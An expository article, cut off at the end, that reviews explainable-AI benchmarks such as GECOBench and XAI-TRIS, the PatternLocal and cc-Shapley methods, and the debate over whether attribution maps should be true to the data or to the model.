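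A rough calculation suggests that the label covariance map would have separated informative from uninformative pixels almost perfectly at the highest signal level, but would have ranked some uninformative pixels above informative ones at a signal share of 0.02. The calculation uses the variant with 8 informative pixels and assumes that the signal is spread evenly over those 8 and the disturbance evenly over 16. At the highest signal level, the covariance of an informative pixel with the label is about six times the random error at the noisiest uninformative pixels. At a share of 0.02, it is only about 1.5 times that error.

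PatternNet and PatternAttribution also scored best for single images, but Wilming and colleagues noticed that the methods' maps "barely resemble features of the instance they were computed for". They suspect that the statistics of the whole training set dominate these maps. With one linear layer this is unavoidable, since PatternNet then passes back the same pattern for every image, apart from an overall factor. The map therefore shows a pattern from the training data, even when a user wants to know why the model classified a particular image as it did. AUROC does not penalise this, because all images share one ground truth.

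### Sentences in three versions

GECOBench extends the comparison to natural language. Wilming and colleagues published the current version in January 2026. They collected sentences from the Wikipedia articles about the 100 most popular books on Project Gutenberg, an archive of free e-books. They kept sentences of at most 30 tokens (words or punctuation marks) that have a human subject and a main verb in the third person singular, and wrote a female, a male and a non-binary version of each. They tried GPT-4 first, but it identified names and gendered terms inconsistently, so four annotators labelled the sentences by hand.

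The GECO dataset has 1,610 base sentences, each in three versions, for a total of 4,830 sentences. It exists in two forms. In one, every gendered word changes, so that "She touches the heart of her Aunt" becomes "He touches the heart of his Uncle" and "They touch the heart of their Parent's Sibling". In the other, only the words about the grammatical subject change, so the aunt stays an aunt in all three versions. The second form is harder because a model has to work out which gendered words refer to the subject.

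Wilming and colleagues trained BERT in several ways and compared it with a small attention model that had not been trained on any other text. In the table, *embeddings* are the lists of numbers that represent words at the network's input, and *attention layers* combine information from different words. The accuracies are percentages averaged over five training runs.

| Model | Parts trained on GECO | All gendered words change | Only subject words change |
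|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-ZS | none | 65.2 | 56.6 |
| BERT-C | output layer | 98.7 | 90.2 |
| BERT-CE | output layer, embeddings from scratch | 99.8 | 96.6 |
| BERT-CEf | output layer, embeddings fine-tuned | 99.8 | 97.4 |
| BERT-CEfAf | output layer, embeddings and attention layers fine-tuned | 99.7 | 98.8 |
| Small attention model | everything, from scratch | 99.5 | 85.1 |

The 85.1% hides a standard deviation of 14.6 percentage points, so at least one of the five runs must have gone badly.

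They applied eight attribution methods to every model: the plain gradient, InputXGradient (which multiplies the gradient by the input), DeepLift (which compares neuron activity with its value on a reference input), Guided Backprop, Integrated Gradients, Gradient SHAP, Kernel SHAP and LIME. BERT splits rare words into pieces, so they summed the pieces' scores before comparing the map with the ground truth. The two baselines were random numbers and the label covariance map, which they call the Pattern Variant.

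No method reached the mass accuracy of the label covariance map on any version of BERT. Integrated Gradients came closest, and LIME and Gradient SHAP also did well. Nearly all methods improved on the small attention model, where InputXGradient matched the covariance map. Wilming and colleagues plot the scores but otherwise give only a rough threshold. Most methods stayed below 0.25 when only subject words changed, and often exceeded it when all gendered words changed.

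A method can have a low mass accuracy, such as 0.25, even when the gendered words clearly stand out on its map. In a hypothetical sentence of 20 words, two of which are in the ground truth, random numbers score 0.10 on average. A method scores 0.25 if it gives each gendered word three times the average importance of the other words, and it would have to give them nine times the average to score 0.50.

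### Why matched sentences suit a covariance map

In most datasets, uninformative words have small covariances with the label by chance, and these lowered the map's mass accuracy in the ten-word example. This error largely disappears in GECO because its sentences are not independent of one another.

Suppose the word "heart" occurs $n_i$ times in base sentence $i$. If no version changes it, it occurs $n_i$ times in each of the $K$ versions. Let $y_k$ be the number that codes the label of version $k$, $\bar y$ the average of these numbers, and $m$ the number of base sentences. The covariance between the word count and the label is then

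$$\mathrm{Cov} = \frac{1}{mK}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{k=1}^{K} n_i\,(y_k - \bar y) = \frac{1}{mK}\sum_{i=1}^{m} n_i \sum_{k=1}^{K}(y_k - \bar y) = 0.$$

The inner sum is zero because deviations from an average always add up to zero. The result holds exactly for any number of base sentences, even one, and for any numerical coding of the labels.

In the earlier example with only female and male sentences, the covariances of "she" and "aunt" were 0.30 and 0.005. If "her" occurs in 40% of the female sentences and in no male ones, its covariance is 0.20. For "She touches the heart of her aunt", the label covariance map assigns 59% of the importance to "she", 40% to "her" and 1% to "aunt". The other words get none, so the mass accuracy is 1, the maximum, even though "aunt" gets almost no importance.

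Attribution methods lack this advantage. They work on one sentence at a time through a network with millions of weights, so they almost inevitably give the other words small non-zero scores. In an example from Wilming and colleagues, several methods gave some importance even to the full stop.

### Where the zeros stop being exact

The derivation assumes that a word either changes in every sentence or in none. Pronouns violate this assumption when only subject words change. From "He gives her a book", the annotators would produce "She gives her a book" and "They give her a book". Here "her" refers to another person and stays the same, so it is not in the ground truth. But sentences such as "She loves her cat" give "her" a large covariance with the label, and a vocabulary-wide map assigns it that score everywhere. If the covariances of "he" and "her" are 0.25 and 0.15, the map's mass accuracy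 on "He gives her a book" is 0.25/0.40, or 0.63.

Wilming and colleagues describe the label covariance map as a baseline for the upper bound of performance on their benchmark. It isn't a strict upper bound on this harder dataset, because a method that distinguishes the two uses of "her" could beat it, though none of the eight methods did.

Verbs are another exception. The non-binary version uses "they", so "touches" becomes "touch" and "is" becomes "are". Nearly every sentence changes in this way, because the main verb in all the base sentences is in the third person singular. The verb form is therefore informative about the label, since "touches" rules out the non-binary class. By the definition of $\mathcal{F}^+$, the verb belongs in the ground truth, but the sample entry that Wilming and colleagues print for "Paul loves his dog" marks only "Paul" and "his". If the three-version data follow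 the same rule, a model that recognises non-binary sentences by their verbs loses points for using a valid clue, and the covariance map also loses points, mostly on common verbs such as "is".

The covariance map in the benchmark may not have used all three versions. The appendix describes data files with only male and female sentences, 2,576 for training and 644 for testing, whereas the main text gives 3,864 and 966. The appendix also lists "he", "she", "his" and "her" as the words that correlate most with the label. If female, male and non-binary had been coded as 0, 1 and 2, "he" would not be on that list, because a word that occurs only in the middle class has zero covariance with the label. The list is consistent with a two-class calculation or one map per class.

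Wilming and colleagues also do not state whether they computed the covariances on the training sentences, the test sentences or both, or how they turned scores for the whole vocabulary into scores for one sentence. The obvious way to do the latter is to give each word its own covariance and rescale the scores within the sentence.

For unaltered words, the choice of sentences hardly matters as long as the versions of a sentence stay together. The published counts are consistent with this, since 3,864 and 966 are three times 1,288 and 322. If the researchers had instead split the 4,830 sentences at random, there would be a 48% chance that a word occurring in a single base sentence had only one or two of its three versions in the training data. Its covariance would then be non-zero, but several hundred times smaller than that of "she".

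The tf-idf values could make a more systematic difference. If a word's count has zero covariance with the label, multiplying it by a fixed weight for the word's rarity doesn't change that. However, many implementations also scale each sentence so that the squares of its values add up to 1, which makes the value of an unaltered word depend on the other words in the sentence. Suppose "heart" has the value 5 before scaling, and the squares add up to 93 in the female version and to 140 in the non-binary version, where "Parent's Sibling" replaces "Aunt". After scaling, "heart" has the value 0.52 in the female version and 0.42 in the non-binary one. If the non-binary versions tend to contain more or rarer words, the tf-idf value of "heart" will covary with the label even though the word itself is not associated with it, and this covariance will not shrink with more data. The effect is probably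 small for most words.

### Two explanations for the gap

Wilming and colleagues offer two reasons why the attribution methods fall short of the covariance map. One is that the methods give importance to suppressor variables, as they did on the linear images. The other is that BERT learned gender stereotypes in its earlier training and still uses words such as "kitchen". They do not expect any method to score perfectly and acknowledge that agreement with the data is only one of several goals for an explanation.

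The suppressor explanation is doubtful for the dataset in which all gendered words change. Suppose each sentence has only a female and a male version, and each female word has exactly one male counterpart. Swapping the words in every pair and reversing all labels then leaves the dataset unchanged. If a linear model has a unique best fit, for example because of a small penalty on its weights, that fit must also stay the same. But reversing the labels flips the sign of every unaltered word's weight, so these weights must be zero and the best linear model ignores the unaltered words.

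English isn't quite so regular, because "her" corresponds to both "his" and "him", and BERT is not linear. Still, the argument shows that unaltered words can do little to help a model trained on these sentences. They can help more when only subject words change. In "her own", for example, "own" suggests that "her" refers to the subject. "Own" occurs equally often in all versions and is independent of the label, but like a suppressor, it helps the model interpret "her", which does depend on the label.

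Nearly all methods scored higher on the small attention model, which had no earlier training. This fits the explanation that earlier training lowered the scores on BERT. But the small model differs from BERT in many other ways. It has one attention layer and embeddings of 64 numbers instead of 768, so its gradients may be easier to interpret.

Alternatively, more of the blame may lie with the attribution methods. All eight methods explain the same trained networks, and what a network relies on does not depend on the method used to explain it. The large differences between their scores on one model must therefore come from the methods, either because some describe the model badly or because they measure different things. InputXGradient's success on the small model supports this interpretation, since most other methods scored lower there.

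A third possibility is that a low-scoring map correctly shows what the model uses. For a sentence labelled "female", InputXGradient gave high importance to "she" when explaining BERT-CE, but ranked the name "Bella" higher when explaining BERT-CEfAf. If "Bella" is the same in all versions of the sentence, it doesn't help predict the label. But BERT has certainly learned that Bella is usually a woman's name, and the fine-tuned model may still use that knowledge. One could test this by replacing "Bella" with a neutral word and checking whether the model's output changes.

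The comparison between versions of BERT reveals more about the models than the comparison with the covariance map, which is the same for every version. When all gendered words change, the four trained versions are between 98.7% and 99.8% accurate, but the attribution methods score higher on BERT-CE and BERT-CEf than on BERT-C and BERT-CEfAf. The attribution maps therefore respond to differences between the networks. Wilming and colleagues conclude that the embeddings contain much of BERT's gender bias and that retraining them reduces it.

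BERT-CEfAf looks like a counterexample, since its embeddings were also trainable. A possible explanation is its learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment to the weights. The rate was 0.000005 for BERT-CEfAf and 0.01 for BERT-CEf, and both models were trained for 20 passes through the data, so the embeddings of BERT-CEfAf probably stayed close to where they started. This is compatible with the claim about biased embeddings, but equally compatible with a purely technical effect. Training with a high learning rate may enlarge the embeddings of the gendered words. Methods that multiply by the input would then give those words more importance, even if the network relied on the other words as much as before.

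## Where covariance misses the informative features

On linear images and matched sentences, covariance with the label detects informative features because their averages differ between classes. But a label can also affect the data without changing any average, which covariance does not detect. *XAI-TRIS*, the image benchmark by Clark and colleagues, has one linear task and three nonlinear ones, and on the nonlinear tasks the label covariance map is blank or almost blank.

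All four tasks use two shapes, a T and an L, each made of four square blocks, in images of 64 × 64 pixels. The background is white noise (independent from pixel to pixel), smoothed noise (neighbouring pixels have similar values) or a greyscale photograph from ImageNet. The derivations below assume that the noise has mean zero.

### Fixed shapes, added or multiplied

In the linear task, images of one class contain the T near the top left, and images of the other contain the L near the bottom right. A pixel has the value

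$$x_j = \alpha\,a_j(y) + (1-\alpha)\,\eta_j,$$

where $a_j(y)$ is non-zero if the shape of class $y$ covers pixel $j$, $\eta_j$ is the noise, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the signal. Code the T class as −1 and the L class as +1. The noise averages zero in both classes, so the covariance is

$$\mathrm{Cov}(x_j, y) = \frac{\alpha}{2}\big[a_j(\mathrm{L}) - a_j(\mathrm{T})\big].$$

The map shows a positive L, a negative T and nothing else. Its absolute values mark exactly the ground truth, which includes both positions.

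This works even when nobody could see the shapes. With white noise, Clark and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.03, after scaling signal and noise to the same total size. A rough calculation that ignores the slight blurring of the shapes suggests that a shape shifts each pixel it covers by only 0.12 standard deviations of the noise. With 36,000 training images, the covariance of a shape pixel is still about 12 times the random error. The map's mass accuracy would be about 0.68, compared with 0.125 for random numbers. The same figures imply that the best possible classifier is right 92% of the time, which fits the 89.7% accuracy of logistic regression.

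The multiplicative task keeps the shapes in the same places but uses them to dampen the noise:

$$x_j = \big(1 - \alpha\,a_j(y)\big)\,\eta_j.$$

The mean of $x_j$ is now zero in both classes, so every covariance is zero, but the variances differ. If the shape multiplies the noise by 0.4, the variance inside it falls to 16% of its usual value, and a network can detect this difference. A linear model cannot, because its least-squares weights, $\Sigma_x^{-1}\,\mathrm{Cov}(x, y)$, are also zero. Logistic regression stayed at chance, while a convolutional network classified all test images correctly on white noise. That network's activation pattern would also be close to blank, because its output nearly equals the label.

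Clark and colleagues subtract each photograph's average brightness, but a pixel can still have a non-zero average across photographs, for example because the sky is usually at the top. Dampening such a pixel changes its class average, so a covariance map would probably show parts of the shapes. How strongly they showed would depend on where photographs tend to be bright.

### Shapes that move

In another task, each image contains a T or an L in a random position, turned by a random multiple of 90 degrees. The shapes are made of blocks of 4 × 4 pixels instead of 8 × 8. Each shape covers 64 pixels, so if all positions are equally likely, a pixel in the middle of the image lies under a T as often as under an L. The pixel's average value is the same in both classes, and so is nearly everything else about its distribution.

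The label covariance map is faint along the border and empty in the centre. The border values appear because an L fills three corners of its bounding rectangle and a T fills two, so an L reaches into the corners of the image slightly more often. Even a strong global map would be of little use, because the ground truth in each image is the shape in that image, and a map that is the same for all images cannot match it. Assigning equal importance to every pixel gives a mass accuracy of about 1.6%.

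### Exclusive-or

The last task puts both shapes into every image at fixed positions, each either added to the background or subtracted from it. In one class, the two shapes have the same sign. In the other, they have opposite signs. All four combinations are equally frequent. With $t$ and $l$ for the signs of the T and the L, the label is $y = t\,l$, and a pixel in the T has the value

$$x_j = \alpha\,t\,a_j + (1-\alpha)\,\eta_j.$$

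The sign $t$ is positive in half of the images with $y = +1$ and in half of those with $y = -1$. The pixel $x_j$ therefore has the same distribution in both classes, so it is independent of the label, not just uncorrelated with it. No measure computed one pixel at a time can find the shapes, even if it uses the pixel's full distribution. All the pixels of the T together also give no information about the label, because they share one sign.

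This conflicts with the statement in *XAI-TRIS* (Clark and colleagues) that the paper's ground truth is equivalent to the dependence definition of $\mathcal{F}^+$ in all three tasks with fixed shapes, including exclusive-or. That definition admits only features that individually depend on the label, so $\mathcal{F}^+$ is empty for exclusive-or. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2026) explicitly states the statistical association property for a "univariate feature", so it cannot be read as a property of groups. A map that marks exactly the two shapes therefore gets full mass accuracy but violates the property at every pixel it marks.

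Another sentence in *XAI-TRIS* does justify the ground truth: a feature can count as important if it is "associated to [the label] by construction". A formal version of this clause would also be useful outside benchmarks. Haufe and colleagues mention the hope that explanations could reveal a disease's link to an interaction between unknown genetic factors. If that interaction were an exclusive-or, a map that marked the genes would violate the one-feature property.

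A feature can be counted as informative if it belongs to a smallest group that depends on the label, meaning a group with no smaller subset that also depends on it. A broader rule, which counts every feature that depends on the label once other features are known, would readmit suppressors. In the two-channel example, $x_1$ depends on the label on its own, so the pair of $x_1$ and the suppressor $x_2$ is not a smallest group. In the exclusive-or task, one pixel from the T and one from the L form a smallest group, and background pixels belong to none.

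### Better maps without a model

Other calculations on the same labelled images may detect informative features that the covariance map misses. These include squaring every pixel before computing the covariance, comparing a pixel's whole distribution between the classes (with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, for instance), and computing the covariance between the label and the products of pixel pairs. The table shows what each would detect on white noise.

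| Task | Covariance | Covariance of squares | Comparison of distributions | Covariance of products |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed shapes, added | both shapes | hardly anything | both shapes | very weak traces |
| Fixed shapes, multiplied | nothing | both shapes | both shapes | nothing |
| Moving shapes | faint frame | faint frame | faint frame | nearly all pixels |
| Exclusive-or | nothing | nothing | nothing | both shapes |

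Squaring the pixels helps when the variances differ, but it is a poor replacement for the ordinary covariance. In the linear task, the covariance between the squared pixels and the label is about as large as its random error, so the shapes can't be distinguished from noise.

For exclusive-or, the products work because $x_i x_j$ has a positive signal when the signs agree and a negative one when they differ. With a pixel $i$ in the T, a pixel $j$ in the L and $y = t\,l$,

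$$\mathrm{Cov}(x_i x_j,\, y) = \alpha^2 a_i a_j.$$

An image of 4,096 pixels has about 8.4 million pairs of pixels, so avoiding false discoveries requires a threshold of about six standard errors. The informative pairs reach roughly 17 standard errors at the signal strength that Clark and colleagues used on white noise. Interactions of three pixels would be much harder to search for, since there are about 11 billion triples.

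Products also distinguish the moving shapes, because an L has two blocks a knight's move apart and a T does not. But this pair of blocks can occur anywhere in the image, so adding up each pixel's scores gives nearly all pixels about the same total. Finding the shape in a particular image requires a calculation on that image.

These maps could do well in an open competition. *EXACT* (Clark, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) describes a prototype platform where researchers submit the code of an attribution method and are ranked on a leaderboard. Participants can download the labelled training images and the trained model, but the platform withholds the test images and their ground truth. On the tasks with fixed shapes, someone could compute a suitable map beforehand and submit code that returns it for every image without running the model.

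### How sixteen methods performed

For each task and background, Clark and colleagues generated 40,000 images and used 90% for training, 5% for validation and 5% for testing. They trained logistic regression, a four-layer fully connected network and a convolutional network, but scored explanations of logistic regression only for the linear task, the only one it could solve. They ran sixteen attribution methods and four baselines that ignore the model: the Sobel and Laplace filters, random numbers and the image itself.

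No method was best throughout. Scores usually fell when smoothed noise replaced white noise, as Clark and colleagues had predicted, because smoothing turns background pixels into suppressors. Permutation importance did well in many tasks with the convolutional network but poorly with the fully connected one. The baselines tended to score about the same, and in some settings they matched or beat several attribution methods. In a smaller version of the benchmark with 8 × 8 pixels, the methods' top-$k$ precision for the convolutional network was mostly no better than the baselines'. In the large version, most methods beat the baselines on this metric.

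The Laplace filter did best on smoothed noise, where it outperformed nearly all methods on both the moving-shapes and exclusive-or tasks. By a rough calculation, the filter multiplies the standard deviation of white noise by about 4.5 but reduces that of the smoothed noise to 1.4% of its original value. The edges of the shapes still stand out because Clark and colleagues blurred them much less than the background. In the linear task the shapes are too faint for their edges to stand out, but in the exclusive-or task the response at an edge is about 2.4 times the standard deviation of the filtered background.

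For the moving shapes, even the unfiltered image shows where the informative features are. Clark and colleagues raised the signal in each task until networks could solve it, and the moving shapes needed a signal so strong that they stand out from smoothed noise by about 5 standard deviations and from white noise by about 11. They warn that these results should be interpreted with caution because objects in realistic images are usually less conspicuous.

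PatternNet and PatternAttribution, which apply the covariance idea to each neuron, did well in the linear task and worse when the shapes moved. Yet they were the best methods for exclusive-or, where an ordinary covariance map is blank. A possible explanation is that a hidden neuron that adds up the pixels of both shapes has a large positive sum when both signs are positive, so those pixels covary with the sum even though none covaries with the label. Clark and colleagues could test the two methods on exclusive-or only with the fully connected network, because the convolutional networks that their software requires often failed to learn the task.

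### Removing the correlations first

Suppressors exist because features are correlated, so one might remove the correlations before training. *Whitening* replaces the features with uncorrelated mixtures of them, each with variance 1. In a 2026 study, Clark and colleagues applied four whitening transforms and a related one, partial regression, to the 8 × 8 images with smoothed noise. They then retrained the models and ran the same sixteen attribution methods.

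Sphering, symmetric orthogonalization and optimal signal preservation brought the average scores almost up to the level of white noise. All three keep each new feature as close as possible to an original one, in slightly different senses. Cholesky whitening, which goes through the pixels row by row and removes from each what the earlier ones predict, helped less. Partial regression, which removes from each pixel what all the others predict, also helped less. The improvement varied considerably between attribution methods.

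The theory in the same study gives a different ranking. For a problem with one informative feature and one suppressor, Clark and colleagues derive that only partial regression gives the suppressor zero weight in the best linear classifier. The two-channel example, with $x_1 = s + d$, $x_2 = d$ and a standard deviation of 2 for $d$, illustrates this.

| Transform | Weights of the best linear model | Covariance of the new features with the label |
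|---|---|---|
| None | (1, −1) | (1, 0) |
| Sphering | (0.83, −0.55) | (0.83, −0.55) |
| Optimal signal preservation | (0.85, −0.53) | (0.85, −0.53) |
| Cholesky, starting with $x_1$ | (0.45, −0.89) | (0.45, −0.89) |
| Cholesky, starting with $x_2$ | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Partial regression | (1, 0) | (1, −0.89) |

After whitening, the weights and the label covariance map are the same, because the covariance matrix of the features is then the identity matrix. But they agree partly because the covariance map has become worse. Whitening mixes signal into the second feature, which was originally the suppressor, so that feature is now associated with the label. Partial regression replaces $x_1$ with $x_1 - x_2$, which equals the signal, and $x_2$ with $x_2 - 0.8x_1$, which is mostly signal. The second feature's weight of zero matches the ground truth for the original features, even though the new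 second feature predicts the label well.

The result of Cholesky whitening depends heavily on the order of the features. Starting with the suppressor gives it zero weight, while starting with the informative feature doubles the suppressor's weight relative to the informative feature's. According to an appendix to the study, the suppressor keeps a non-zero weight in either order, but its formula apparently leaves the class means in the old order after swapping the features. In practice nobody knows which pixels are suppressors, so getting the favourable order is a matter of luck.

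### PatternLocal: a pattern for one input

Whitening requires training a new model. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) introduces PatternLocal, which instead corrects the explanation of an existing model. It does this by computing an activation pattern in the neighbourhood of the input being explained.

1. Choose an input $x_\star$ and a way of describing inputs, such as the pixels themselves or the average brightness of small patches.
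2. Fit a linear model that imitates the trained model near $x_\star$, for example with LIME. Call its weights $w$.
3. Take the training examples and give each one a weight that decreases with its distance from $x_\star$.
4. Compute the linear model's output $\tilde y = w^\top x$ for these examples.
5. For each feature, compute its weighted covariance with that output and divide by the output's weighted variance plus a penalty $\lambda$:

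$$a = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_\star(x, \tilde y)}{\mathrm{Var}_\star(\tilde y) + \lambda}.$$

The map depends on the trained model through $w$, and on the input through $w$ and the neighbourhood. Gjølbye and colleagues considered but rejected using the true label in step 4, because the result would explain the task instead of the model.

An exclusive-or problem with a suppressor illustrates PatternLocal. The features are $x_1 = s_1 + d$, $x_2 = s_2 - d$ and $x_3 = d$, and the label is the sign of $s_1 s_2$. At a point where $s_1 = 2$ and $s_2 = 1$, the model's gradient is proportional to (1, 2, 1), so the suppressor $x_3$ gets a quarter of the importance. PatternLocal returns (1, 2, 0).

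The proof, however, uses the covariances of the whole dataset, which is correct only if the neighbourhood is very wide. If $d$ has variance 1 and the distance weights follow a bell curve of width 1, the result is proportional to (0.58, 0.92, 0.17), and the suppressor still receives 10% of the importance. As the neighbourhood shrinks, its covariance matrix approaches a multiple of the identity matrix, and the pattern approaches the gradient. Users therefore have to trade off removing suppressors against describing the data close to the input.

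On the *XAI-TRIS* images, with a fully connected network, PatternLocal clearly outperformed the other attribution methods for exclusive-or and moving shapes. But for moving shapes on smoothed noise, the Sobel and Laplace filters did as well or better. When Gjølbye and colleagues increased the share of smoothed noise in the exclusive-or images, PatternLocal stayed stable while every other method got worse. They did not test the multiplicative task.

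A weakness of the comparison is that Gjølbye and colleagues tuned each method's settings to maximise the earth mover's score on validation images with known ground truth. PatternLocal had four settings to tune, LIME had one, and the plain gradient had none. Real data has no ground truth to tune on, so a user could not expect the same advantage.

The second test used Oliveira and colleagues' brain scans with artificial lesions, reduced to 128 × 128 pixels. PatternLocal and LIME assigned importance to patches of similar pixels instead of single pixels. The table shows the published errors converted into scores where higher is better, first for complete maps and then for maps that keep only importance values above 0.9 out of a maximum of 1.

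| Map | Earth mover's score, complete | Mass accuracy, complete | Earth mover's score, above 0.9 | Mass accuracy, above 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatternLocal | 0.83 | 0.03 | 0.90 | 0.17 |
| LIME | 0.83 | 0.03 | 0.80 | 0.02 |
| Laplace filter | 0.87 | 0.04 | 0.82 | 0.00 |
| Sobel filter | 0.86 | 0.05 | 0.72 | 0.00 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.83 | 0.46 |
| Gradient SHAP | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.84 | 0.45 |

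With complete maps, PatternLocal performs worse than both edge filters and the gradient-based methods. When a threshold keeps only the strongest pixels, PatternLocal has the best earth mover's score, but Integrated Gradients still places far more of its importance on the lesions. That share varies widely between scans, with a standard deviation of 0.43, because the few remaining pixels lie either on a lesion or well away from one. Given these results, Gjølbye and colleagues overstate their case when they claim that PatternLocal consistently outperforms existing methods on both benchmarks. Using patches also limits PatternLocal's performance, because a lesion seldom fills a whole patch.

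### Breakfast and blood glucose

PatternLocal, like the label covariance map, relates each feature to an output separately. Martin and Haufe (2026) argue in *cc-Shapley* that such one-feature measures avoid suppressors but miss interactions, and that measures that consider several features together need causal knowledge to avoid suppressors.

They imagine a doctor who tests a patient for diabetes after the patient has eaten breakfast. Blood glucose is

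$$G = 85 + 0.4\,C + 40\,Y + U,$$

where $C$ is the amount of carbohydrate in the breakfast, $Y$ is 1 if the patient has diabetes and 0 otherwise, and $U$ is noise with standard deviation 10. Diabetes has a probability of 15%, and $C$ has mean 60 and standard deviation 25. Breakfast and diabetes are independent.

With a glucose value of 140 and no other information, the probability of diabetes is about 61%. If the doctor learns that $C$ was 100, it falls to 2%, because the breakfast accounts for the high value. If $C$ was 60, it rises to 94%. A Shapley value averages the change in prediction from adding a feature over the possible orders of adding features, so for breakfast it is

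$$\phi(C) = \tfrac12\big[P(Y{=}1\mid C) - P(Y{=}1)\big] + \tfrac12\big[P(Y{=}1\mid C, G) - P(Y{=}1\mid G)\big].$$

The first bracket is zero. For the patient who ate 100, the second is 0.02 − 0.61, so breakfast gets an attribution of about −0.30. Someone reading the explanation could conclude that a large breakfast protects against diabetes.

The label covariance map avoids this mistake because $C$ has zero covariance with diabetes. To show why one-feature importance is still not enough, Martin and Haufe use a label that is the product of two independent features, $Y = X_1 X_2$. The example does not work as printed because the features are 0 or 1, so $X_1 = 1$ raises the average of $Y$ from 1/4 to 1/2 and $X_1$ is important on its own. If the features are −1 or +1 instead, the average of $Y$ is zero whatever $X_1$ is, and the example becomes the exclusive-or problem.

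Their solution, cc-Shapley, changes how the other features enter the calculation. Instead of observing the other features, one imagines setting them by intervention:

$$I_{\mathrm{do}(S)}(X_j) = E[Y \mid X_j, \mathrm{do}(S)] - E[Y \mid \mathrm{do}(S)].$$

The symbol $\mathrm{do}(S)$ means fixing the features in $S$ from outside, which cuts the links to their usual causes. If a doctor sets a patient's glucose to 140 with an infusion, then neither the glucose value nor the patient's breakfast is informative about diabetes, so breakfast gets zero importance. Prescribing a fixed breakfast makes the glucose value more informative, so the benefit of knowing the breakfast is credited to glucose.

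In a second simulated example, patients fast before the test, and the features are glucose, average blood sugar and body mass index. Ordinary Shapley values make a high body mass index appear to lower the risk of diabetes. A high index raises both blood values even without diabetes, so it can help explain a patient's given blood values and make diabetes less likely. cc-Shapley gives the index positive importance, as it has when considered alone.

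Causal knowledge is sometimes necessary, as two invented stories show. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ each be −1 or +1, and let $y = x_1 x_2$ in every example. In the first story, two genes $x_1$ and $x_2$ jointly cause a disease $y$. In the second, the disease comes first, and a disturbance $x_2$ randomly flips the sign of a measurement $x_1$. Both stories produce identical data, but cc-Shapley gives importance to both genes in the first and only to $x_1$ in the second, where $x_2$ is a suppressor. No calculation on the data alone, including the rule of smallest groups, can tell the two stories apart.

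To compute cc-Shapley values, the user must know the causal graph or be able to infer it. The number of feature sets to consider also doubles with every additional feature, and each set needs new prediction models. Martin and Haufe add that the method assumes each feature has the same meaning throughout the dataset, which is generally not true of pixels. The definition of cc-Shapley values includes the label and the process that generated the data but no particular trained model, so the values, like a label covariance map, are the same for every model trained on those data.

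## Should an explanation be true to the data or to the model?

A map that does not depend on the trained model can suit a scientist who wants to learn about diabetes, because she needs *data-centred correctness*, which means that the map agrees with the relation between features and label in the data. Such a map cannot help a hospital choose between two diabetes models. That choice requires *model-centred correctness*, often called *faithfulness*, which means that the map agrees with what the trained model computes. The two standards conflict most clearly over suppressor variables, which are independent of the label but useful to the model.

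### The case for the data

*Explainable AI needs formalization*, by Haufe and colleagues, starts from how people use explanations. Some look for flaws in a model, some look for variables related to a disease, and others want to know what to change to get a better result. Haufe and colleagues argue that all of them assume a highlighted feature is related to the outcome. For a scientist, a highlighted suppressor is a false lead, which is why Gjølbye and colleagues call it a false positive.

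A correct statement about a model can still mislead an auditor who is checking for discrimination. In the example of the disease marker whose normal level differs between the sexes, a model that uses only the marker confuses ill women with healthy men, so its errors depend on sex. If the model also uses the patient's sex, its large weight on sex removes this dependence. An auditor who responds to that weight by deleting sex from the inputs makes the model less fair. Haufe and colleagues make this point about hiring, where a model's weight on a protected attribute may either exploit the attribute or remove its influence.

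They also doubt that "the model uses this feature" has a clear meaning. In one of their examples, $x_1 = y - x_2$, with $x_2$ independent of the label $y$. The best model adds the two features and gets exactly $y$, so its output is independent of $x_2$. If somebody changes $x_2$ in the real world, $x_1$ changes with it and the output stays the same. Changing $x_2$ affects the output only if somebody overwrites its value in the model's input and leaves $x_1$ alone.

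### The case for the model

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish faithfulness from *plausibility*, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. They describe a judge who receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a plausible but unfaithful explanation. The judge rules based on reasons that played no part in the prediction.

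A useful explanation can also be unfaithful to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn when to trust the model and would perform better, although the highlights reveal nothing about how the model works.

For this reason, they would exclude human judgement and human-provided labels from a test of faithfulness. Such labels describe what the model should do, but people also need explanations of its mistakes. A ground truth computed from the data, though not a human opinion, has the same limitation because it stays the same whether the model is right or wrong.

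The suppressor's influence on the output can also matter in practice. Suppose the electrode for $x_2$ comes loose in the two-channel example and reads zero. The model $x_1 - x_2$ now outputs $x_1$, and its accuracy drops from 100% to 69%. An engineer would want to know about this risk in advance, but the label covariance map doesn't reveal it because it gives $x_2$ zero. In *Feature salience*, Clark and colleagues note that a model trained to suppress unwanted variation does not necessarily get worse on data without the suppressor. That is true if the disturbance itself disappears, since both channels are then free of it, but not if the disturbance remains and only its measurement fails. The loose electrode is therefore a counterexample to Haufe and colleagues' claim that the statistical association property is necessary for diagnosing models.

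The label covariance map is the same for every model, so it cannot explain what distinguishes one model from another, but it easily passes some tests of faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg note that a method is commonly called unfaithful if it gives different explanations for models that make the same decisions, or for similar inputs with similar outputs. The label covariance map does neither, because it never changes. It violates only the reverse requirement, that dissimilar decisions should have dissimilar explanations.

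In *GECOBench*, Wilming and colleagues concede that data-centred correctness is "only one goal of interpreting machine learning models", and their study also depends on model-centred correctness. They infer that BERT has a gender bias partly from the importance that attribution methods assign to words outside the ground truth, and this inference is valid only if the attributions describe BERT. A method with the statistical association property would assign no importance to "kitchen" even if BERT relied on it. The method would get a perfect score but fail to reveal the bias that the benchmark is meant to measure.

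### One set of numbers, two readings

In *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, Wilming and colleagues derived formulas that let both sides argue from the same classifier. It is the best classifier for two features with correlated noise, whose weights have the ratio $w_2/w_1 = -c\,s_1/s_2$. Scaling the weights to length 1 gives

$$w_1 = \alpha = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + (c\,s_1/s_2)^2}}.$$

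A simple deletion test sets one weight to zero and measures the increase in squared error:

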